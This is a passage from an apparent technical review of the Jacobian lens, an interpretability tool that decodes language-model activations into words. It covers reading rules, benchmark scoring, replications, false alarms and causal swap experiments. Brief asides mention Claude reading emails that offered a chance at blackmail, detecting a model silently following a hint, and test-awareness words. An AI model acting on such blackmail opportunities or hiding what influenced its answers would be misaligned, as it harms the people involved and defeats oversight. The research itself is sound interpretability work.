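The lower border is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues drew it after looking at the statistics, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish workspace representations from output ones. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the middle layers too, so a word in the workspace band is not necessarily an intermediate concept.

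Agreement between lenses follows a similar pattern. Up to about layer 33, the three lenses hardly ever have the same top token. From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens shows intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly doesn't. From about layer 62, the Jacobian and logit lenses become more alike, while the tuned lens continues to show the coming output. All three converge in the last few layers. A disagreement at layer 50 is therefore normal and is little evidence of whether a word is right, but a disagreement in the bottom row suggests a mistake in the lens or the code.

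### Rules for reading a page

Gurnee and colleagues wrote reading rules for an AI agent that used lens read-outs to investigate transcripts. For each position it queried, the agent received a list of the top 25 tokens. The researchers told it to treat the list as a "bag of ideas" rather than a sentence, and to look for families of related words instead of one exact term. They warned that a single layer can be noisy, and that an idea is more credible when it appears in several layers or at several nearby positions. They also told the agent to quote the line it relied on so that someone could check it.

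An experiment with word lists shows why it matters to read related words together as a family. After the model had read only "shark", the read-out contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A reader who took each word separately might conclude that the model was representing a submarine. When Gurnee and colleagues used lists of 80 related words, the read-out contained nearly the whole list after the model had read only the first few. They interpret this as the model representing the shared category through its members.

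With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the workspace band at any one time, where a word counts as present if it ranks in the top 25 at one or more layers. At a single layer, only one or two were present. A reader who looks at only one row can therefore miss much of what the band contains.

Related words are not independent evidence. The J-lens vectors of similar words point in similar directions, so whatever raises the score of "fraud" is likely to raise that of "fake" as well. Ten synonyms in a cell may all reflect one component of the activation. To get a less repetitive list, Gurnee and colleagues search for a small set of J-lens vectors that together come close to reconstructing the activation. In the workspace band, typically about 25 vectors improve the reconstruction more than random directions would. This roughly indicates how many words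 in a cell might be meaningful, although the words this method selects are not necessarily the 25 with the highest scores.

Agreement across layers has the same weakness. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so neighbouring rows share much of their content, and a word that leads in one row by accident would often lead in the next too. Agreement across positions is more informative because each position has its own activation, though attention can copy information between positions. In their own test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the agent read-outs from layer 71 only, so it could compare neighbouring positions but could not apply the advice about layers.

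These rules help with words that mean something, but even Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers. The cause might be noise from averaging the Jacobians, a concept with no single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. They usually find the read-outs in the workspace band interpretable, but they have not measured how often.

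## How reliably do the plots show concepts a model is known to compute?

A fair test must specify beforehand which word to expect and where, because any grid can look convincing in hindsight. When Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, they built such a test by writing six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts are known in advance, as "spider" is for the web-spinning question.

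The sets cover questions that chain several facts ("multihop"), associations, multilingual prompts, sums with a fixed order of operations, poetry and typos. For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position and checked the read-outs there at every layer. All the concepts are single-token words, so the results don't apply to concepts with names longer than one token.

### How the scoring works

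A concept counts as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. Pass@1 is the strictest version and the closest to what the grid prints. The researchers summarized each lens with one number, the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first.

Suppose a test has four concepts whose best ranks are 1, 10, 100 and 5,000, and k runs from 1 to 1,000. Pass@k is 25% until k reaches 10, 50% until it reaches 100, and 75% after that. These three stretches have equal width on a logarithmic scale, so the area is the average of the three values, 0.5. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 adds as much to the score as moving it from 10 to 1. If k ran to 10,000, the same four ranks would score 0.58, so scores from tests with different ranges of k are not comparable.

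The test is lenient because a concept passes if it ranks in the top k at any layer. A concept that ranks fifth in one layer scores the same as one that ranks fifth in ten, although the second would be much easier to notice on a slice page. When k is large, a concept can also pass by chance. If a lens assigned ranks at random and independently in the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2, a given word would reach the top 10 in at least one layer about 1% of the time, and the top 1,000 about 62% of the time. Chance passes are less likely in a real model because neighbouring layers are similar, but a rank near 1 is still much stronger evidence than a place in the top 1,000.

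The test measures how often a lens misses a concept that should be there, but not how often it shows a word that corresponds to nothing in the model.

### Three lenses, two rankings

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both.

The lenses differ on a multihop prompt whose answer is "red". Across the layers, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards and never ranks "Mars" first.

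The tuned lens skips ahead because training rewards it at every layer for matching the model's final prediction. If an early activation hints at what kind of word the answer will be, the lens does best by immediately printing the most likely word of that kind. "Mars" appears further down its list in some layers, below predictions of the output. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break.

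The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens then comes closest to the model's prediction at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is further from it than the logit lens through most of the network.

Anthropic's researchers regard the Jacobian lens's poor prediction of the output as an advantage, because they found that the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the computation behind it. I think they are right that the two goals conflict, since a lens that shows "Mars" when the answer is "red" will score worse on prediction. But a lens that showed nonsense would also score badly, so poor prediction alone doesn't show that a lens is good. The case for the Jacobian lens depends on the concept test and on experiments that alter the activations.

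### Repeating the test on open models

The people who invented the lens also wrote the test, so independent results matter. The closest replication is *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive page that applies Anthropic's prompts to a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It uses a lens fitted on 100 Wikipedia passages and does not test the tuned lens. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets.

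The invited LessWrong review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, reports a looser replication on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer's team fitted their lens on 25 prompts and had to write new test sets suited to the model's abilities.

| Prompt set | Anthropic's test: Jacobian lens's lead over logit lens | Qwen3.5-0.8B: Jacobian score | Qwen3.5-0.8B: logit score | Qwen 3.6 27B: outcome |
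|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 | Replicated |
| Order of operations | Substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 | Failed |
| Multihop | Modest | 0.530 | 0.262 | Ambiguous |
| Multilingual | Substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 | Replicated |
| Association | Modest | 0.053 | 0.003 | Low scores, judged a success |
| Poetry | Substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 | Failed |

The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in all six comparisons on the small model, but only four of the wins are large. On poetry, both lenses failed, and the difference between 0.039 and 0.031 means little. On associations, the Jacobian lens's winning score was also close to zero. The large wins come mostly from the middle of the network, but even at its best layer (17 of 24), the Jacobian lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did for only about 60% of the concepts. In the early layers, it did so for 16%.

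A low score can also result from the model's limitations. If a model with 0.8 billion parameters doesn't plan its rhymes, no lens can find the planned word. The reviewer therefore stresses matching the difficulty of the prompts to the model. Without a check that the model can do the task, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to the lens or the model.

The 27B results are harder to interpret. Associations scored poorly, but the reviewer counts them as a success because the test accepted only one correct word per prompt, and relevant words ranked much higher than others when the team inspected examples by hand. That may well be fair, but the reviewer made this judgement after seeing the results. On multihop questions, the effect first looked weak but real. The team then found that swapping the answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate's. The reviewer suspects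 that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The reviewer suggests that experimental error or a weaker model may explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

The team also used a different score, the harmonic mean of the ranks, which depends mostly on the best ranks. For the four concepts in the earlier example, it is 3.6. Moving the third concept from rank 100 to rank 10 lowers it only to 3.3, but raises the area score from 0.50 to 0.58. The two tests could therefore give different results for how much a lens has improved, even on the same prompts.

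Yan and colleagues ran the six tasks on a third Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, and counted the cells in the whole grid that had the concept in their top ten. This count is closer to what someone looking at a slice plot would notice. The average was 40 for multilingual prompts, 20 for poetry and 17 for multihop questions, but only 5 for associations. Longer prompts have more cells, so the counts don't show which task is easiest. Results for poetry were better than on either of the other Qwen models, perhaps because the count covers every position instead of one chosen beforehand. Keeping only the most influential 20% of position pairs improved the results on every task except multihop questions. They did not include the logit lens, so their results can't show whether the Jacobian lens was better.

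### The Eiffel Tower

*JLence*, the independent reimplementation, tests four models on a single prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Jacobian lens ranks "France" first at layer 6 and has "Paris" in the top five from layer 7 to layer 13. With the logit lens, "Paris" does not stand out from noise until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, "Paris" reaches the top at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens.

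| Model | "Paris" under the Jacobian lens | Logit lens is noise until |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Top five, layers 7–13 | About layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Roughly 11th to 61st, layers 8–10 | About layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | About 89th, layers 7–8 | About layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | First by layer 25 | Layer 31 |

These differences are large, but the test mostly tracks "Paris", which is the answer and would not count as an intermediate concept in Anthropic's benchmark. Anthropic's researchers criticise the tuned lens for this same tendency to show the answer early. Because the tower is in Paris, a model could also associate "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris" directly, without using the fact that France is the country.

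"France" is the more useful word to follow. In the smallest Qwen model, it appears in earlier layers than "Paris", as a two-step calculation would require, but in Gemma-2-9b it ranks just below "Paris" in the same layers. The web-spinning prompt in *J-Space* is a clearer example because the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate word several layers before the logit lens does. Each of these examples is a single prompt.

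### What the failed GPT-2 replication measured

The clearest negative result comes from an independent researcher who compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on GPT-2 small and medium. The first metric was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer it did better by only one rank (220 versus 221).

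A coding mistake is an unlikely explanation. The researcher's derivatives matched the effect of perturbing the network to within about one part in a million, and fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. But the metric measures next-token prediction, so the result is not evidence about intermediate concepts. Anthropic's researchers had also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at next-token prediction. GPT-2 is also a favourable model for the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues had found to work reasonably well on it.

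One of the researcher's follow-up experiments shows how misleading the metric can be. Setting all but the largest 1% of J's entries to zero made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the next token, so a lens can score well by always ranking them high.

The second metric measures how much probability each lens gives to the next five tokens. The Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens here, although one might expect it to do well because it averages over effects on later positions. On GPT-2 small, it gave these tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability than the logit lens did, with no improvement for tokens further ahead. On GPT-2 medium, it gave about 140 times less probability to the first token and between 850 and 1,450 times less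 to the other four.

In the published figures, the gap is smaller at every distance in the medium model than in the small one, which contradicts the researcher's conclusion that it widened in the larger model. The gap does grow with distance, at least up to the third token.

Probability is also a harsh measure for this lens. The lens isn't trained to give realistic probabilities, so it can put nearly all the probability on one word and leave almost none for the rest. If a read-out puts 99.9% on "spiders" and the text continues "has eight legs", the lens scores very badly, even though "spiders" may be the right concept. Using ranks would have avoided this problem. Most upcoming tokens are also ordinary words such as "the", and there is little reason to expect a lens for concepts to favour them.

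These objections don't fully refute the result. If the Jacobian lens's advantage comes mostly from later positions, as the reviewer argues, the gap should shrink with distance, but it doesn't. I count this as modest evidence against that explanation in small, old models. Neither metric tests whether the lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

### False alarms

A reader of a slice plot needs to know how often a prominent word is wrong and how often a real concept is missing. The best control for this is in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). The researchers gave large open models problems followed by meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and used the logit lens to decode the activations at the filler. In one task, DeepSeek V3 had to solve a chain of equations. After the researchers combined read-outs across cells and subtracted what was common to all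 prompts, the middle value of the chain was among the top five numbers for 95% of the problems. The figure fell to about 1% when they scored each problem against another problem's list, so the numbers depended on the particular problem and were not just numbers that often appear.

Brauer and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both numbers were readable even when it answered wrong. The sum was in the top two for 22% of the problems it answered correctly and 2% of those it got wrong. This is some of the best evidence that read-outs can track a computation, because the word missing from the read-out matches the step that failed.

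Other tests did find false alarms. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes language models that receive pictures through an added component. In one large model, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on patches of a cat until about layer 45, even though the pictures contained no dog. The Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* documents a weakness of the Jacobian lens, which can score the same unrelated words high in layer after layer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, then decoded the changes in its weights. Switching from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens improved the typical rank of the whale words within a layer from 158 to 15.5, but the repeated unrelated words pushed their rank over all layers combined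 from 62 to 69. The J++ lens improved that combined rank to 4. These results come from decoding weight changes rather than activations, but they are another reason not to trust a word merely because it fills a column.

A commenter on the LessWrong review checked a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B for false alarms, using the task of detecting when the model had silently followed a hint. Lens read-outs scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on the words in the transcript, a smaller lead than the commenter had required beforehand. On control prompts without hints, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter calls chance. If 0.5 means guessing, as it usually does in such tests, the stated range of 0.532 to 0.659 is slightly above chance, so the lens may have detected a little structure where there was none.

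### Does the lens work better on larger models?

Which lens better predicts the model's output in the middle layers seems to depend on the model, and the Jacobian lens isn't always worse, at least when only the top token counts. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matches the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens was level or ahead. At layer 19 of the 7B version, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens also led in the middle layers, but the logit lens overtook it near the output. These results measure next-token accuracy, not concept recovery.

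Ostrow and colleagues also found that the effects the Jacobian lens favours were concentrated in fewer directions in Qwen3-14B, the largest Qwen model they tested, than in the smaller models. This difference may be related to size, but they did not test whether it makes the read-outs more accurate.

Other results don't fit a simple trend. The two lenses were practically tied on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, far more than any other open model in these comparisons. For both numbers and their sum, the two lenses' signals were strongest in the same cell, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other. This may be because Brauer and colleagues compared the lenses at their best cells. In other comparisons, the Jacobian lens's advantage tends to appear in layers where the logit lens still gives noise, and comparing the best cells would not show it.

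In the picture test, the Jacobian lens worked from the first layer in one large model but was weak in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it worked only in the last layers. The logit lens was stronger in the late layers of all three Qwen models. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images. For most questions put to one of them, SenseNova-U1, each lens ranked the name of an unmentioned object in its top ten. But they did so at the best later token, usually a chat-formatting marker, and rarely at the layer where the researchers had inserted the activation, so the choice of token and layer can matter as much as the choice of lens.

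These studies differ in model family, training, task and scoring as well as model size. To isolate the effect of size, someone would need to run the same six sets, with the same scoring, on several sizes of one model family, using only prompts that each model answers correctly. Until someone does that, a lens's record on Claude is a poor guide to its accuracy on a small open model, so it is worth testing a few prompts with known intermediates on the exact model before relying on its plots.

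## Does the model use the concepts that the plot shows?

A word can be readable in an activation without contributing to the answer. Layers write information that is often useful later, but later layers may not use it on a particular prompt. The Jacobian lens doesn't rule this out, because a direction that usually influences the output may not do so for the prompt in the plot.

To find out, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes in the way the word predicts.

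### The coordinate swap

The main tool for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the coordinate swap, which exchanges one concept for another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The formula is

`h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)`, where `c = V†h`

The two columns of the matrix V are the J-lens vectors of the two words at that layer. c contains the activation's two coordinates, which measure how much of each vector it contains, and σ swaps them. V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which is needed because the vectors for similar words overlap.

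Suppose activations have three numbers and h is (5, 0, 7). The vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of h with the "ant" vector is 3, but only because the "ant" and "spider" vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse accounts for this overlap and gives coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". Swapping these coordinates gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus the unchanged (0, 0, 7), which is (3, 4, 7).

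An ablation only removes a concept, so ablating "spider" in this example leaves (0, 0, 7). If the answer then gets worse, the "spider" direction probably mattered, but many kinds of damage can make an answer worse. A swap is a more demanding test because it should produce one particular wrong answer.

Gurnee and colleagues usually apply the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, then let the model finish its computation. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swap "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state, it answers 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

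The method also works on concepts that are not facts. Sonnet 4.5 completes the line after "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appears in the read-outs before the model writes any of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changes the ending to "morning light". The change to "morning" matters most, because the model writes that word before the rhyme. When a Chinese prompt asks for the opposite of "small", swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changes the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

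Another prompt described a series of choices the model had made between A and B, ending with A, and said that the last choice had made it either happy or sad. The read-outs at the final full stop contained words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these plans reversed the model's next choice in both versions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls this result especially convincing, because the model would not need such a plan at the full stop just to predict the next token.

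### Two-step questions and the smuggled answer

Gurnee and colleagues ran a systematic test on 50 factual questions that each had a known intermediate concept. They swapped that concept for a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the matching answer became the model's top prediction. These swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

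The vector for "spider" might partly overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also swap the numbers, so the answer could change even if the model never used the animal to work out the number.

If so, the animal swap should start working at the same depth as a direct swap of "8" for "6". In tests over different ranges of layers, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median than swapping the answer. The model apparently uses the intermediate concept before the answer's direction matters.

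The reviewer considers a subtler version of the worry. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might add "capital city" to a general direction for Frenchness and get "Paris" without a separate step through "France". Swapping either word would then disturb the same Frenchness, so the two swaps should work about equally well. In Sonnet 4.5's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate word works better, so the reviewer thinks this explanation is unlikely.

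The smuggling explanation is harder to dismiss for Qwen 3.6 27B, where the reviewer found that swapping the answer worked better. The comparison of depths covers only Sonnet 4.5, and only the trials in which the swap succeeded. The explanation looks weak for those trials, but a reader who swaps words in a small open model should repeat the check.

### Is the readable part the part that matters?

A successful swap shows that a J-lens vector can change the answer. But other directions that carry the same concept might change it just as well, and then the readable part would have no special role.

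To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For each concept, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The result was a probe, a direction that stands for the concept. They then split each probe into the part that 25 J-lens vectors could reconstruct and the remainder. The reconstructed part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

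| What they swapped, on 90 two-step prompts | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Readable part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row concerns how the remainder has an effect. Later layers might respond to the altered remainder by changing the readable part to match. When the researchers prevented this by holding the concept's readable coordinates at their values from an ordinary run, most of the effect disappeared.

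However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the question is about China and the swap puts in France, the model has "France" in the remainder and "China" in the readable part. The 6% shows that the readable part nearly always determines the answer when the two conflict. This is strong evidence that the readable part matters, but weaker evidence that the remainder would have no effect if the readable part were absent.

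The same split shows a larger difference when the model reports on itself. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. It said "Soccer", but after they swapped in "Rugby" it said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps along J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five predictions in 88% of trials. For separately built concept vectors, the new item reached the top five in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the readable coordinates fixed, the rate fell from 5% to zero.

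These rates are not comparable with the 70% for two-step questions, because reaching the top five is easier than reaching first place. The test is also easier to pass. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect changing them to change what the model outputs next.

In a related and more informative experiment, the researchers told the model that they might plant a thought in its activations, then added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. When the model reported what it had detected, it named lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in most trials. The vector did not make the model write "lightning" earlier in its reply, so it acted as something the model could report when asked rather than as a general push towards the word.

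The remainder may still have effects that the model does not report. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes repeating the planting experiment on Llama-70B with the two parts separated. When only the remainder was added, the model denied that anything had been planted, but the remainder had causal effects.

### One swap, many questions

If the model represents "France" in a form that many of its circuits can use, a single swap should change its answers to many questions about France. Swapping "France" for "China" did change the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia.

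The full test covered four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), each with four items and four kinds of question. Each item can be swapped for the three others in its category, so each kind of question gives 12 swaps, and the sixteen kinds give 192. The right new answer came first in 76 of these swaps (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

Success rates varied widely by category. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, swaps of number words never succeeded, and months and animals together accounted for the other 34 successes. *J-Space* treats the overall result as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. That seems right for the average across categories, but for countries the concept controls the answer almost completely.

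When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the new one was often further down the list. Failures were most common when the original word was only weakly present in the activations before the swap. Number words were the weakest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because the model handles small numbers outside the readable part of its activations, or because its directions for them don't line up with the J-lens vectors for the corresponding words.

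For a reader of slice plots, this means that a faint word is a poor candidate for a swap.

### Patching a sum

The model computes with some of the numbers that appear in its read-outs. The test case is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of Claude Opus 4.5's read-outs one after another.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this order with a method that doesn't use the lens. For each intermediate number, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the number had its true value and over many where it had another value. They added the difference between the two averages to the activations at one layer at a time and measured how far the output moved towards the answer that the new value implied.

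Changing 21 altered the model's answer at around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 altered it at around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers. These are about the depths where each number first reaches the top of the read-outs. Because the patches came from averages of activations, the agreement can't be an artefact of the lens, so the reviewer counts it as significant corroboration.

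Coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5 add evidence about what the model does with each number. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top prediction, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, so the different answers must come from what the model does next. Merely pushing the model towards numbers associated with 63 would not explain this difference.

The word "doubled" also appeared in the decoded activations, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 17 or 4, the numbers in the first addition, had essentially no effect. Judging by the swap, "seventeen" plays no part in the result, even though it can be read in the model's activations during this sum.

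### "Spanish" in four tasks

The clearest case of a word that the plot shows but the model does not use comes from an experiment on languages. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short prose passages whose language was obvious but never named. For each passage, they asked the model to name the language (explicit report), answer a question that depended on the language (flexible inference), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through (anomaly detection).

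They then swapped the language's name for another across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage with a swap to French.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
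| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, a model that relied on the swapped word should have answered "No", because a French sentence would not stand out in a passage it treated as French.

The pattern held across eight passages. Without the swap, the model did all four tasks correctly, and the language's name appeared in the read-outs at similar rates in each task. After the swap, answers in the first two tasks followed the new language on essentially every trial, while continuation and anomaly detection barely changed.

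A slice page would show "Spanish" for all four tasks, but nothing in the grid would show which tasks depend on the word. The model must have some other record of the language, because it still writes correct Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic and the affected ones flexible, but say they can't predict which kind a new task will be.

If the swap at the question's tokens didn't change the passage's activations, the model could have taken the language directly from the passage when it continued the text. The experiment would then show that the model doesn't use "Spanish" at the question, but not whether it uses it elsewhere.

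A word can also serve different functions at different depths. In a test on 63 items, the researchers used sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one.

Ablating the "France" vector in the late workspace layers (75 to 92) made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name France or avoid it, as expected if those layers prepare the output. Ablating it in the early workspace layers (38 to 54) had almost no effect when the model was told to name France, but made it say the word about five times as often when told to avoid it. Ablating another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The "France" vector in the early layers therefore seems to help the model avoid saying the word.

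The test is based on psychology experiments in which people are asked to avoid an answer that has just been brought to mind. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggested it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare the early layers' role to that of the prefrontal cortex in suppressing an automatic response. Even if that comparison is wrong, when a heatmap shows "France" ranking high from layer 38 to layer 92, the high ranks may reflect two different functions.

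### "Texas" in two places

An independent test on a small open model shows that the token position also matters. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer that lets the user edit any cell of the grid and rerun the layers above it. In one example, Gemma-3-4B-it completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" is among the top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, and it appears again at the last token from layer 23.

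Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 changes the answer to "Sacramento", but the same replacement at the last token makes the model say "California", even though the question asks for the state's capital.

| Swap of the state or country | US cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| At the city's token | 92% | 98% |
| At the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the model gave the new capital. Edits of the same size in random directions never produced the new capital. The rates look better than those for Claude partly because Zahedi and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, picked the best layer, and added the new word at four times the strength of the old one.

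To find out when the model stops using the city's token, "Slice Plots of a Language Model's Internal State" replaces whole activations with ones from the same question about Oakland. Replacing the activation at the city's token changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Replacing the activation at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25. The paper calls this point the handoff, because by then attention has carried the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

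They conclude that the model works out the capital from the "Texas" at the city's token, not from the later copy. Swapping the later copy can change the word that comes out, but it has little effect on which capital the model finds. A plot that prints "Texas" in both places doesn't show this difference.

### What a swap can and cannot prove

A successful swap shows that the answer depends on the swapped component at those layers and positions, but not that the model normally goes through the steps in order. For the world cities in the Gemma test, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. Yet swapping the country redirected 98% of the answers. The model may have both a shortcut and a route through the country, and a strong enough swap may cause the route through the country to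 determine the answer.

A failed swap is even weaker evidence about whether the model uses a concept. Zahedi and colleagues also tried swaps on antonyms and English–French translation, and at most 7% succeeded. Replacing the whole activation at the same token worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the model was certainly using information stored there, but the lens didn't detect it. In the early layers, the lens ranked these words about 200th at their own tokens.

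Words with many dictionary senses did worst, probably because averaging Jacobians blurs them. Zahedi and colleagues suggest checking that the lens can read a word at its own token before swapping it.

Errors in the lens also do more harm in an experiment than in a plot. As the review points out, ablating an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept. Pushing harder to remove the rest also pushes harder along the wrong part of the direction. A small effect may therefore mean that the concept hardly matters or that the ablation left most of it in place.

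Ablation is also harder to interpret in long answers, because removing a word's direction can stop the model from writing that word, and the rest of the answer depends on what it has already written. The reviewer raises this problem about ablating words linked to being tested, where the model's behaviour could change because of its altered wording rather than an altered belief. The spider and capital tests avoid the problem because they measure only the next token.

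The most basic objection is that the lens was built to find influential directions. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long argue that this could explain why J-lens vectors have such wide effects inside the model. Splitting the separately built probe doesn't fully answer this objection, because the lens still determines which part of the probe counts as readable.

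But the effects are too specific to be explained by influence alone. Swapping in "ant" changes 8 to 6, and swapping in "China" gives Beijing, Chinese or Asia depending on the question, whereas a direction that merely had a large effect on the output could change 8 to almost anything. Butlin and colleagues accept that the result is far from trivial, but they are unsure whether these words belong to one shared system, as the workspace theory implies, or reach the output by many separate routes that happen to pass through readable directions. Swapping one word at a time can't settle this. We would need to know which parts of the model act on the words in the read-outs and how the words get there, which Gurnee and colleagues say they have not yet worked out.

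## What does a slice plot leave out?

A cell can represent more than one idea, but the grid prints only one word for it. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model copied an unrelated sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", fruit words and animal words alternated down the ranking, so a grid would show only one of the two concepts. When one concept had a word in the top ten, the other did too 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a shuffled control.

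A reader can find the hidden word by opening the full list. The lens causes the other omissions, so the full list has them too.

### Concepts with long names

The Jacobian lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has a vector for a concept only if the concept's name is a single token. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the read-out contained "black" but not "blackmail". For a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot". "Prompt injection", which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, appears as separate entries for "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

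Gurnee and colleagues measured this loss on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse as the names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that such averages give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

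The vocabulary determines which concepts have single-token names. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that a model that splits numbers into digits, as many do, may have a direction for twenty-two but no token to show it. Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole question. The reviewer's team found single tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the read-outs for ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse that look like prose until the line break. These tokens became less common when the team added clarifying text. Pushing the activations away from them made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, although the reviewer calls the results preliminary. The reviewer suspects that other models have similar states, which an English vocabulary could not show in one token.

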